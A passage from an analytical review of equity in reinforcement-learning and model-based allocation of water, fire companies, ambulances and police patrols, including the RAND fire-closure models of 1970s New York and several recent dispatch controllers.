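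Both reservoir studies measure equity between water uses, which correspond only partly to places. Other recent work on learned reservoir control leaves equity out. *MARLIN* (2025), a controller for networks of reservoirs, has goals for safety, supply, ecology and efficiency. It can give populated areas more weight in flood protection, but it has no goal for how evenly places share the water. The single-dam task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for RL, rewards meeting daily demand and avoiding overflows and shortages.

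### One water truck and four villages

Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, rewarded a controller only for equity. They simulated a drought in which one tanker truck supplies villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. The truck holds 60,000 liters and delivers in multiples of 15,000. After each trip, the reward is one minus the Gini coefficient of the water available per person, so perfect equality scores 1.

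The simplest controller always takes the action with the highest immediate score. In the test, the smallest village started with no water, and this controller never sent the truck there.

For example, if the 25 people in the smallest village have no water and everyone in the other three villages has 200 liters, the score is still 0.989, because those 25 people are only about 1 percent of the population. The smallest possible delivery would give them 600 liters each and lower the score to 0.979. In the model, however, this village uses 100 liters per person an hour for irrigation when it has plenty of water. After three hours its supply would fall to 300 liters each, and the score would rise to about 0.995 if the other villages' supplies stayed the same. A controller that plans only one step ahead does not account for this later improvement.

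Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained two controllers with RL to maximize the average score over time. At each step, both could choose only actions with an immediate score within 0.1 of the best available. The second also received a penalty whenever the score fell below 0.7, and training adjusted the penalty's weight automatically, much as in HCRide.

| Controller | Average equity score | Fell below 0.7? |
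|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 0.71 | Many times |
| Learned | 0.84 | Once |
| Learned, with a penalty below 0.7 | 0.81 | Never |

The controller with the penalty brought water to every village, but the penalty didn't guarantee this. With one village dry, the score could still be 0.989, far above the passing threshold. Counting each village equally instead of each person would lower that score to 0.75, which would still pass. A minimum amount of water per person would protect the smallest village directly.

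The advantage of the penalty was also less clear in a larger test with 1,000 random starting points, where both controllers averaged about 0.82 and fell below the limit about 5.6 percent of the time. But when the researchers tightened the restriction on actions from 0.1 to 0.01 without retraining, the controller trained with the penalty fell below the limit 3.6 percent of the time, compared with at least 18 percent for the one trained without it.

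The score is based on how much water a village has left, not how much it has received, so a village that uses its water quickly soon appears short again and can receive more deliveries. This is reasonable if the extra use meets a basic need, but less so if one village is irrigating while another saves its drinking water.

### Three households sharing a limited supply

Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki (2023), in *FAIRO*, measured equity by how often households got enough water. They simulated three households with different daily routines, each with its own tank, sharing a supply too small to meet all their needs. A household counted as satisfied when its share plus its stored water covered at least 80 percent of its current demand.

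The controller records how often each household has been satisfied and identifies the one whose record differs most from the others', whether better or worse. It then raises, lowers or keeps that household's share of the water until another household's record differs most. It learns which adjustment to make through reinforcement learning. The reward depends on how similar the households' satisfaction records are and how well the supply meets demand.

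The table shows the percentage of time steps in which households were satisfied. The household figures come from fitted curves, so they don't exactly match the overall averages.

| Rule | Average | Best-served household | Worst-served household |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 53.5 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Taking turns | 51.7 | 59.6 | 46.2 |
| Equal shares | 30.5 | 49.5 | 20.5 |
| Shares in proportion to demand | 25.4 | 26.7 | 24.4 |

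Taking turns did much better than equal shares partly because a household counts as satisfied only if it receives at least 80 percent of its demand. If three households each need 100 liters and 150 are available, equal shares give everyone 50 and satisfy nobody. Taking turns satisfies one household by giving it 100 liters and the others 25 each. The measure treats a household with 25 percent of its demand the same as one with 79 percent, so it may not be suitable for drinking water.

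FAIRO's average was only slightly higher than with taking turns, but it almost eliminated the 13-point gap between the best- and worst-served households. It took about 10,000 time steps, or six weeks of simulated time, to learn this, and the results cover 12.5 days after that. The households have no position on a network, so the study can't show what happens to the one farthest from the source.

### Pumps and the far end of the pipe

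Friction lowers the pressure along a water pipe, so homes far from a pump can get a weak flow when others are using water. Farms at the end of an irrigation canal are at a similar disadvantage because farms upstream can draw water first. Yang and colleagues cite a study that made service more even in an Italian pipe network by choosing where to place control valves, and another that developed equity measures for a canal system in the Indus basin.

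RL research on pumps has focused on energy, cost and keeping the network within its operating limits. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, used data from a utility with six tanks and 18 demand zones. Their reward gave a weight of 0.7 to keeping tank levels within limits and 0.3 to energy cost. In simulation, the controller had 87 percent fewer violations than the utility's past operation and cut costs by 0.2 percent. The paper does not report service by zone, and a tank at the right level does not guarantee good pressure at every tap it supplies.

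Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, came closer to measuring service by place. Their objective gives half its weight to the share of nodes with acceptable pressure and the rest to pump efficiency and limited use of the tanks. On a simulated network of 399 nodes, the controller scored about 98 percent as high as a conventional optimizer.

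The objective counts only the number of nodes with bad pressure, so the score is the same whether they are scattered across the network or all at the far end. If 20 of the 399 nodes lost adequate pressure, the score would fall by 0.025, and an eight-point gain in relative pump efficiency would offset that. Hajgató and colleagues report only the combined score, although their controller observes the pressure at every node. Their tests also use random snapshots of demand, so the results cannot show whether the same homes have low pressure day after day.

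## Fire company closures in New York City in the 1970s

Distance also matters in fire protection because a fire can grow until an engine arrives. In the 1970s, New York City closed fire companies based partly on mathematical models from the New York City-RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and the RAND Corporation, a military think tank. The journalist Joe Flood blames those models in his book *The Fires*. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, says the models led the city to withdraw fire protection from its poorest neighborhoods, which then burned.

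Analysts wrote the models and estimated a few constants from data. None of the models learned a policy by trial and error, unlike the systems that researchers now train to dispatch ambulances. Fire officials, not software, decided which companies to keep.

A fire company is a crew with an engine, which pumps water, or a ladder truck. Between 1963 and 1968, annual fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 to 227,000 while firefighting resources barely changed, according to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Kolesar was one of the RAND analysts. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, an average of nearly one an hour.

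### What RAND built

The best-known result began as a guess by the project's leader, Edward Blum, that response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies, since distance is the square root of area. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed it with theory, simulations and measurements. In its simplest form, the law is

$$D = c\,\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}}$$

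where $D$ is the average distance to a fire, $A$ is the area of a district, and $n$ is the number of places where companies are stationed. The constant $c$ depends on the layout of streets and firehouses. Quadrupling the number of firehouses halves the distance.

Green and Kolesar call the firehouse-siting model the simplest and most influential of RAND's models. This kind of analysis calculates the response times that a proposed set of locations would produce. Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, gives an example from Yonkers, just north of the city, where moving one engine company slightly north would cut the longest response time in its region from 5.5 minutes to 4.5.

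The relocation algorithm came closest to a modern controller. When every company in an area is out at fires, dispatchers move companies from elsewhere into some of the empty firehouses. New York had to do this about ten times a day, using a list of planned moves that assumed only one fire at a time. *An Algorithm for the Dynamic Relocation of Fire Companies* (Kolesar and Walker, 1974) describes an optimization program to replace the list, and *Fire truck relocation during major incidents* reports that the department adopted it.

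### Why a dense district looks cheap to cut

Suppose two districts each cover 16 square kilometers, and $c$ is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. One district has 4 companies and the other has 16, each in its own firehouse.

| District | Average distance | After closing one company | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 companies, all free | 1.20 km | 1.39 km | 0.19 km |
| 16 companies, all free | 0.60 km | 0.62 km | 0.02 km |
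| 16 companies, 12 of them busy | 1.20 km | 1.39 km | 0.19 km |

A map of firehouses doesn't show how many companies are busy, so it makes a dense district look like the obvious place to close one. If fires usually occupy 12 of the district's 16 companies, only 4 are free to answer the next alarm. Closing one company leaves 3 free, because the same fires still occupy 12. The district loses a quarter of its free companies, the same share as a district with only 4 companies, all of them free, would lose.

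RAND's analysts knew this. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* gives the expected travel time as

$$ET = \alpha + \beta\left(\frac{A}{n-\lambda\,ES}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $\lambda$ is the alarm rate and $ES$ is the total time that companies spend on an average alarm. With 8 alarms an hour and 1.5 company-hours per alarm, $\lambda\,ES$ is 12, the average number of busy companies, and the formula subtracts it from $n$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from New York data, and the city based its changes to the number and location of engines partly on this analysis.

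Subtracting the average number of busy companies can still understate the harm. If 10 companies are busy half the time and 14 the other half, 6 or 2 are free. Closing one leaves 5 or 1, and the average distance in the example rises by 0.40 km, twice the increase calculated from the average of 12. Analysts could avoid this error by applying the formula to each hour separately. The difference mattered in New York, where about half of the Bronx's companies were typically out on calls at eight o'clock on a summer evening. In *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of Flood's book, Wolfe quotes that figure from a RAND report. She is a member of the family of John O'Hagan, the fire chief whom Flood criticizes. Her account is partisan, but it draws on the department's annual reports and on court records.

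The distinction between stationed and free companies was especially important for "second sections", backup companies that shared a firehouse with a busy one. The distance calculated with Kolesar and Blum's law depends on the number of locations, so it doesn't change when one of two companies is removed from a firehouse. Help has to come from farther away only when the remaining company is out. The department disbanded or moved ten of its twelve second sections in 1972 and 1974.

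RAND had reason to doubt that second sections relieved their neighbors. In 1967, the department added Engine 85 to the Bronx firehouse of Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. A year later, the two companies were the busiest engines in the city. Dispatchers had orders to send three engines to every alarm if three were available, so the new company mostly served as an extra engine at trash fires and false alarms.

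The department's remedy was adaptive response, in which it first sent fewer vehicles to alarms that were probably minor. This reduces $ES$ in the formula. If it lowered the average number of busy companies in the dense district from 12 to 11, the city could close one company and still have 4 free. The residents and firefighters who sued the city alleged that smaller responses had increased deaths and fire losses.

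### Equal averages or the lowest total

Even with an accurate travel-time model, where companies should go depends on the objective. Walker describes a hypothetical city with ten companies and two regions of similar size, one with many fires and one with few. Minimizing the total response time to all fires puts eight companies in the first region and two in the second, while equalizing the regions' average response times puts five in each.

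Under the square-root law, if one region has eight times as many alarms as another and all companies are available, total travel distance is lowest with eight companies in the busier region and two in the quieter one. Companies in the quieter region then travel twice as far on average. Dividing the companies equally removes that gap but raises the total distance by 14 percent, because companies travel farther in the riskier neighborhoods.

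Walker saw problems with both extremes and thought that cities would compromise. He also wrote that people in the quiet region probably paid more taxes and should not be "penalized for being careful". This argument treats fires as a matter of personal conduct, although a tenant in a decaying building has little control over the wiring or the neighbors. *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* made the choice an adjustable parameter, with the lowest citywide travel time at one end and equal regional averages at the other.

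The procedure that O'Hagan described to a federal court in 1974 came closer to equalizing average response times. The department divided the city into 21 regions and seven types of fire hazard. It used a RAND allocation model to find areas where average response times were disproportionately low compared with similar areas, then chose companies to close there after calculating the effects on distance, response time and workload.

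Comparing similar areas should have kept the department from measuring Harlem against the suburbs of eastern Queens. But an average does not reflect how many people experience the delay. An extra 0.02 km on each of 10,000 responses adds 200 km of travel, slightly more than the 190 km added by an extra 0.19 km on each of 1,000 responses.

### Which companies closed

In November 1972, the fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and relocated seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. The judge in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), a federal lawsuit against the changes, noted that two of the disbanded companies and five of the relocated ones were in "ghetto areas". Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant went from 72 engines to 67, a cut of 7 percent. The judge thought the plaintiffs had raised substantial questions about discrimination, but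 he refused to block the plan.

The city announced eight more closures in late 1974. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), witnesses for the plaintiffs testified that minorities made up 90 to 99 percent of the population in seven of the eight areas. The judge doubted that more than five were minority areas, but assumed seven for the sake of argument. He still allowed the closures because he accepted that the city had used neutral data to choose the companies, and he called their location "fortuitous". That description is doubtful, because closures chosen to keep average response times low tend to fall in areas with many firehouses, and New York had put many firehouses where fires were common. The plaintiffs later withdrew both lawsuits, so neither produced a final ruling on discrimination.

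In July 1975, the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies, by Wolfe's count, but reopened all of them within three weeks. Seven more closed that November, none of them in the Bronx. Her list for 1965 to 1977 gives these totals:

| Borough | Companies opened | Companies closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 10 | 5 |
| Brooklyn | 8 | 8 |
| Manhattan | 2 | 9 |
| Queens | 0 | 4 |
| Staten Island | 1 | 2 |

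The Bronx appears to have fared best in these figures, partly because the count starts in 1965 and so includes the expansion of the late 1960s. The figures also leave out special units, of which the department closed 45. According to Wolfe, Flood counts 34 closures among the city's busiest units alone. Flood and Wolfe also disagree about what counts as a closure. When the department disbanded a Bronx second section in 1972 and formed a new ladder company at the same address, Flood counted a closure and Wolfe did not.

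### What happened to fires and housing

The department's annual reports, as Wolfe cites them, show structural fires peaking in 1976.

| Year | Structural fires, city | Structural fires, Bronx | Bronx fires in vacant buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 | 1,885 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 | 4,130 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 | 4,613 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 | 3,473 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 | 2,127 |

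Between 1969 and 1976, structural fires rose by 28 percent in the Bronx and 20 percent citywide. Vacant buildings account for almost nine-tenths of the Bronx increase, but the 1975 and 1976 figures also include partly vacant buildings in poor condition, so the categories don't match exactly across years. Civilian deaths citywide, by contrast, peaked at 310 in 1970, fell to 245 in 1975 and rose to 289 in 1976.

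The Bronx lost about 303,000 residents during the 1970s, and 38 of its 340 census tracts lost at least half their housing units. The total loss from fire is much less certain. Penguin Random House says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people, while Harvard Magazine's *Joe Flood ’04 writes about "The Fires" that nearly claimed New York* (2010) puts the loss at roughly 600,000 homes, a far larger figure because most homes house more than one person. At least one of Flood's local figures also looks wrong. He writes that a tract in the Soundview neighborhood went from 836 buildings to nine, but according to Wolfe, the census recorded 836 housing units there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980.

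### The dispute over causes

The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), they largely blame RAND's recommendations for the fires in the South Bronx and elsewhere. In *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (1983), a study of Bushwick in Brooklyn, Rodrick Wallace argues that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires that spread from place to place and kept recurring. If fires did spread this way, a small loss of protection could have done much more damage than one would expect from the added travel time.

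Alarms nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, before any of the disputed closures, so the closures cannot have started the rise, though they could have made it worse.

RAND's own research implies that longer trips alone had little effect. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* classed a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 percent of a building's contents. In buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires that were serious when companies arrived typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile. At that rate, the extra 0.19 km in the example would raise the share by about 0.6 percent. But severity on arrival does not reflect how many companies come or how exhausted the crews are.

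Kolesar and colleagues (1975) found in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* that traffic and time of day had only minor effects on fire engines' speed. Flood attacks this conclusion. Wolfe replies that the measurements did show speeds about 20 percent lower in the morning rush. But she explains that the analysts recruited companies with moderate workloads, to spare the overtaxed ones, and counted only trips that began at a firehouse. The busiest companies often went straight from one fire to the next, so the data represented them poorly.

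The RAND analysts answered the Wallaces in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), complaining that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations. Wolfe, citing this reply, notes that the Wallaces had projected 340 civilian deaths for 1976 and that 289 people died. The projection was too high, but the error does not show how many people would have died if the companies had stayed open. Green and Kolesar dismiss the critics as "left-leaning commentators" and point to annual savings of $5 million on a budget of $375 million. Those savings are evidence that the models were useful to the department, but not that poor neighborhoods were adequately protected.

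Budgets and political choices also determined the cuts. Rider and Jacobs (1975), in *An Analysis of New York City Fire Department Expenditures*, found that wages made up over 95 percent of spending, so large savings had to come from staff. In 1974, Mayor Abraham Beame announced twelve company closures, and O'Hagan persuaded him to accept eight along with other savings. The models could help choose which eight to close but did not set the number. Flood accuses O'Hagan of altering results to protect politically powerful neighborhoods. Wolfe answers that Flood's evidence is an aide's remark that O'Hagan had models rerun when he disliked the results, which could equally describe normal checking. If Flood is right, some of the blame belongs to the officials who overrode the models rather than to the models themselves.

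Other explanations concern the buildings and their owners. *68 Degrees*, a history of the city's heating rules, describes rising unemployment, a collapsing tax base and fuel prices that threatened landlords with insolvency. The increase in vacant-building fires is consistent with abandonment, but earlier fires could have emptied some of those buildings. Arson is also hard to measure. Investigators confirmed 3,600 to 4,600 cases a year between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, a senior fire chief estimated that 25 to 40 percent of structural fires were arson, which would mean 12,700 to 20,400 cases that year.

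## Ambulance and police dispatch

Ambulance services, like New York's fire department, have to answer each call while keeping vehicles free for the next one. Most dispatchers send the closest available ambulance, and in many places the crew returns to a fixed station afterwards. Researchers have trained controllers that shorten the average response time, but the average can improve while service gets slower in parts of a region.

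### Why the closest ambulance is not always the best choice

Suppose one ambulance waits in the east of a region and another in the west, and someone between them calls for help. The eastern ambulance is 5 minutes away and the western one is 6. While the chosen ambulance is out, anyone who calls from its side has to wait 15 minutes longer for the other one. The chance of such a call is 40 percent in the east and 10 percent in the west.

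| Ambulance sent | Response to this caller | Expected extra wait for a later caller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 5 minutes | 0.4 × 15 = 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Western | 6 minutes | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Sending the western ambulance makes this caller wait a minute longer but cuts expected waiting later by 4.5 minutes. It also leaves one side of the region uncovered, because fewer people are likely to call from there.

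Researchers solved the two-ambulance case in 1972, but the problem grows quickly with the fleet. Fifteen ambulances, each free or busy, can be in 32,768 combinations. Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to handle larger fleets. When a call comes from place $j$, their controller sends the free unit $a$ with the lowest value of

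$$t_{a,j} + J(B \cup \{a\})$$

where $t_{a,j}$ is the unit's response time, $B$ is the set of units already busy, and $J$ is a learned estimate of how much longer later callers will wait with all of those units out. In the example, $J$ is 6 minutes with the eastern ambulance out and 1.5 with the western one out. The closest-unit rule amounts to setting $J$ to zero.

The controller learns $J$ from simulated calls, much as Lyft's system learns drivers' future earnings from trips. It then updates its dispatch rule and repeats the process.

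Hua and Zaman tested the method on an imaginary region with 30 places and fleets of 5, 10 and 15 units. The learned policies responded about three seconds faster on average than the closest-unit rule. They also cite an earlier study in which the best dispatch policy reduced the share of late arrivals by 18 percent, so the gain depends heavily on the setting and the objective. Hua and Zaman report no results by place, so it is unclear which places benefited.

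### Where ambulances wait between calls

Controllers can also decide where an ambulance goes after it finishes a job, which is called redeployment. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained a controller to make both dispatch and redeployment decisions in San Francisco. They computed the best decisions for past days with every call known, then trained a model to imitate those decisions using only what a dispatcher would know at the time, such as how many ambulances were free nearby and where people had recently called from.

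The training data came from a single week in October 2023, and the test simulated the following weeks' calls. Both comparison policies sent the closest ambulance. One returned each ambulance to a fixed station, and the other sent it to whichever station was closest when it finished a job. With 25 ambulances at night, the best model reduced the average response time by 13 percent compared with fixed stations and 8 percent compared with the closest station. In the afternoon, when the fleet was busier, the reductions were 7 and 2 percent. With 50 ambulances, about the number in the city's data, the reductions were 19 and 28 percent.

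The learned policy's objective was average response time, with no equity term, but Rautenstrauß and Schiffer report that the improvement was particularly clear in quiet areas in the west and south of the city. Ambulances moved towards busy districts under the closest-station rule and were already based there under fixed stations. The learned policy left more of them within reach of quiet districts.

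This is compatible with the two-ambulance example. Adding a tenth vehicle to a busy district shortens trips much less than adding a second to a quiet one, according to the square-root law that RAND's analysts used for fire engines. If the existing rules put too many ambulances in the center, moving some out can improve both the average and service in the outskirts. When ambulances are scarce, the best average is more likely to come from concentrating them in the center.

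The evidence for the quiet areas is a map of dispatches between midnight and 6 am on one night, with 50 ambulances. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer do not give response times by district. San Francisco is also compact, so its quiet districts are much closer to the next ambulance than a remote village would be.

Much of the evidence on rural and urban service comes from planning models rather than controllers that move ambulances during the day. The review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* found that research on whole emergency systems addressed equity most clearly in models for choosing locations, some of which considered rural and urban access.

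### Time limits and small towns

Emergency services often measure coverage, the share of calls an ambulance reaches within a time limit. Suppose one ambulance serves two towns that are 30 minutes apart. The large town makes 90 calls a month and the small town makes 10. Driving within either town takes 3 minutes, and the time limit is 15 minutes.

| Where the ambulance waits | Response, large town | Response, small town | Calls reached in time | Average response |
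|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the large town | 3 min | 33 min | 90% | 6 min |
| 10 minutes outside it | 13 min | 23 min | 90% | 14 min |
| Halfway between the towns | 18 min | 18 min | 0% | 18 min |
| In the small town | 33 min | 3 min | 10% | 30 min |
| Each town on alternate days | 3 or 33 min | 33 or 3 min | 50% | 18 min |

A controller that maximizes coverage keeps the ambulance within 15 minutes of the large town and never reaches anyone in the small town in time. Minimizing the average response time also favors the large town, but cutting the small town's wait from an hour to 16 minutes would improve the average and leave coverage unchanged.

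The result also depends on the time limit. If it were 18 minutes, waiting halfway between the towns would cover every call in both. Whoever sets the limit can therefore decide whether any of the small town's calls count as covered.

Adding ambulances may not help the small town at first. If each ambulance is busy 30 percent of the time, the first one stationed in the large town is free for 63 of the 90 calls there. A second covers another 19, which come when the first is busy and the second is free. The first ambulance in the small town would cover only 7, so a coverage optimizer gives the large town two ambulances before it gives the small town one. *A Spatial Decision-Support Framework for Assessing Road Network Efficiency* describes a coverage model for Vestfold, Norway, that suggested a similar pattern, with backup ambulances in urban areas and single units in rural ones.

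Real demand can be just as concentrated. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues, 2026) simulates the ambulance service in the Italian province of Rieti, which has 13 ambulances at 12 bases. The model is a planning tool, not a learned controller. Of the 12,114 calls in its 2023 data, 52 percent came from the zone around the city of Rieti and 10 percent from the two quietest zones combined. Ambulances reached 62 percent of urgent calls within 20 minutes.

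Based on these numbers, a rural improvement has little effect on an overall target. If the share of calls reached in time rose by 10 percentage points in the city's zone, the province's figure would rise by about 5 points. The same improvement in both of the quietest zones would raise it by only 1 point.

Maximizing total benefit can favor cities even when help does more good per call in rural areas. *Ahead of the ambulance* studied which volunteers an emergency charity, LIVES, should train to treat patients before an ambulance arrives. Training rural volunteers does more good per call because they are more likely to arrive before the ambulance. But cities have more calls, so the plan that maximized total benefit put most of the trained volunteers in urban areas and widened the gap with rural ones.

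### Rotating ambulances among stations

If a fleet cannot cover every zone at once, it can at least avoid leaving the same zones uncovered every day. Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, designed an optimization program that plans a month of ambulance positions. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min\ \left(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\right), \qquad y_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_i(t), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i(t) \ge f\,n \ \text{ for every day } t$$

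where $\tau_i(t)$ is 1 if zone $i$ has enough ambulances within reach on day $t$ and 0 otherwise. The average $y_i$ is the share of the $T$ days on which the zone is covered. The program narrows the gap between the most and least covered zones while covering at least a fraction $f$ of the $n$ zones every day. Another constraint limits how many ambulances can change stations from one day to the next.

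Rotating ambulances among locations helps make coverage fairer because an ambulance cannot be in two places at once. Lodi and colleagues prove that spreading decisions over time cannot improve fairness if planners can divide a resource in any proportion and its benefits are proportional to the amount. In that case, planners could give everyone their average share every day.

The plan also has to cover the whole month at once. Suppose one ambulance serves three zones for two days. Station A slightly helps zone 1 and does nothing for the others. Station B fully covers zone 2 and gives zone 1 half the benefit of full coverage, and station C does the same for zones 3 and 1. A controller that picks the most equal arrangement each day always chooses A, because all three zones get little or nothing. Using B one day and C the next gives each zone the equivalent of one full day's coverage.

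#### Results in Utrecht

The main test used data from Utrecht in the Netherlands, with 217 zones, 18 stations and 19 ambulances. A zone counted as covered if enough ambulances could reach it within 15 minutes, and the number required ranged from one to four depending on population density. The table shows the plans for 30 days with no limit on how many ambulances could move overnight.

| Minimum share of zones covered each day | Days of coverage for the worst-served zone | Average share of zones covered |
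|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22 | 95.4% |
| 90% | 23 | 92.0% |
| 85% | 25 | 90.5% |

A fixed arrangement that met the 95 percent minimum could leave up to ten zones uncovered for the whole month. With rotation, the worst-served zone was covered on 22 days. The best-served zones were covered on all 30 days in every plan, so the program narrowed the gap without cutting their service.

Lowering the daily minimum from 95 to 85 percent gave the worst-served zone three more days of coverage but reduced coverage across all zones by about 320 zone-days out of 6,510. Some of this loss may have been avoidable, because the program does not try to maximize coverage beyond the minimum. Lodi and colleagues found several plans with a 90 percent minimum that were equally good for the worst-served zone but covered between 91.5 and 92.0 percent of zones on average.

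Rotation also requires many vehicles to change stations overnight. With a 95 percent minimum, the worst-served zone still got 22 days when up to 40 percent of the fleet could move, but only 15 days in the best plan found with a limit of 30 percent. With limits of 10 or 20 percent, the software found no plan within 20 minutes of computing time.

Rotation does not help a patient who falls ill on one of the eight uncovered days, but it spreads that risk among the zones. The program gives each zone equal weight regardless of population, so it protects small places more than a target based on calls would. The results are days of planned coverage rather than measured response times, because the program does not simulate individual calls.

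### OPTIC-ER and underserved communities

Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, presents a learned dispatcher for underserved African communities and says its reward makes it equitable. The system chooses which facility should respond to an emergency in Rivers State, Nigeria, where services are concentrated around the city of Port Harcourt. The simulation includes 184 facilities, and the controller trained on 2,000 simulated incidents, 60 percent of them clustered around population and industrial centers and the rest spread at random. For sending facility $j$ to incident $i$, the reward is

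$$r = 1 - \alpha\,(t_{ij} - t_i^{*})$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the travel time, $t_i^{*}$ is the travel time from the fastest suitable facility, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each minute of avoidable delay.

The penalty is the same wherever the incident happens, which Tonwe says changes the goal from "fast on average" to "as fair as possible, everywhere". But the reward only compares each choice with the best choice for the same incident. If help can reach a city resident in 5 minutes and a villager in 60, choosing the fastest facility earns the maximum reward of 1 in both cases, and the 55-minute gap doesn't affect the reward.

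The reward also leads to the same decisions as minimizing travel time, because $t_i^{*}$ is fixed for a given incident and the facility with the shortest travel time therefore always has the highest reward. The decisions could differ if sending an ambulance to one caller left fewer for the next, but OPTIC-ER treats every incident as a separate one-step problem and assumes that facilities never run out of vehicles. The dispatcher therefore never has to choose between a caller in the city and one in a village, which is the conflict that makes ambulance dispatch difficult and that Hua and Zaman's $J$ represents.

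The test results confirm that the controller can find the fastest facility.

| Method | Fastest facility chosen | Average avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIC-ER | 100% | 0 min |
| Closest facility | 62.94% | 17.37 min |
| Standard neural network | 2.54% | 53.11 min |

The task is easier than it seems because the controller's input already includes each facility's travel time and how much slower it is than the fastest one. A short program that picked the shortest travel time from the same table would also score 100 percent. The comparison shows that choosing the closest facility without considering the roads can cause long delays, although the simulation assumes a constant driving speed and ignores traffic.

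The 100 percent score on new incidents also covers only the 197 of 500 test incidents that Tonwe counts as solvable. The other 303 apparently had no suitable facility that the controller could reach by road. Some of them may reflect gaps in the map, since Tonwe found disconnected roads in the data, but others could be in the places with the worst service. Even among the solvable incidents, the fastest response that any dispatch decision could achieve averaged 31 minutes, compared with 11 minutes in the training set.

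OPTIC-ER's planning tool does more to address inequality between places, because it identifies districts with slow service and proposes sites for new facilities. For example, it estimates that one new healthcare facility in the Khana district would cut the average response time there from 19 minutes to 5. Tonwe acknowledges the assumption of unlimited vehicles and plans to add capacity limits, which would make it possible to test whether the dispatcher itself treats places fairly.

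### Police patrol and dispatch

Police cars usually patrol between calls, so their patrol routes affect how quickly they can respond. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (Repasky, Wang and Xie, 2024) trains patrol and dispatch policies together. One neural network guides all the cars as they patrol their assigned areas, or beats. The dispatch policy matches free cars to waiting calls by solving an optimization problem that uses learned estimates of how each match will affect later calls. Training alternates between the two policies, holding one fixed while improving the other.

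The reward penalizes response times. The waiting list has limited space, so when it is full and a new call comes in, the system drops the call that has waited longest and takes a further penalty. In the equity-based version, the reward at each step is

$$R = -\sum_{j\ \text{dispatched}} \rho_j\,T_j \;-\; 2\sum_{j\ \text{dropped}} \rho_j\,W_j$$

where $T_j$ is the response time to call $j$, $W_j$ is how long a dropped call had waited, and $\rho_j$ is a weight that depends on where the call came from.

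Repasky and colleagues used an artificial map with a busy area of 20 locations and a quiet area of 99. Each location in the busy area was ten times as likely to produce a call as one in the quiet area. They compared an efficient policy, which weighted all calls equally, with a fair policy that used different weights. They also tested a heuristic in which cars patrolled at random and the closest free car took the next call. Times are in simulation steps.

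| Policy | Response, busy area | Response, quiet area | Gap | Overall response | Calls dropped, busy area | Calls dropped, quiet area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 9.07 | 12.0 | 2.96 | 10.0 | 63.5 | 30.8 |
| Efficient | 8.11 | 11.8 | 3.66 | 9.28 | 49.3 | 38.8 |
| Fair | 8.95 | 11.7 | 2.75 | 9.86 | 63.4 | 29.9 |

The efficient policy had the fastest overall response and the largest gap in response time between the busy and quiet areas. It improved service mainly in the busy area, the source of about two-thirds of calls. The fair policy reduced the gap by 0.91 steps, but almost entirely by slowing responses in the busy area. Responses in the quiet area were only about 0.1 steps faster.

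Dropped calls are better evidence for the fair policy. Each simulation produced about 1,000 calls. The efficient policy dropped roughly 7 percent of calls from the busy area and 12 percent from the quiet area, while the fair policy dropped about 9 percent in both. The response times don't reflect this benefit because they exclude dropped calls. But the heuristic dropped calls at least as evenly, and its response times were only slightly slower than the fair policy's. The two differed more clearly in where cars spent their time, with a much larger share in the quiet area under the fair policy.

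It is also unclear how the weights produced this result. The fair policy weighted calls from the quiet area half as much as calls from the busy area, although the quiet area already had slower service. One would expect this to widen the gap. Repasky and colleagues chose which stage of training to use partly by comparing response times and patrol coverage in the two areas, which may explain some of the difference between the policies.

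#### The Atlanta test

Repasky and colleagues also simulated three beats in southwest Atlanta, with one car in each. They used about 90,000 police calls from 2009 to 2012 to estimate where incidents happen. For comparison, they built a policy from two days of real patrol movements and a first-come, first-served dispatcher.

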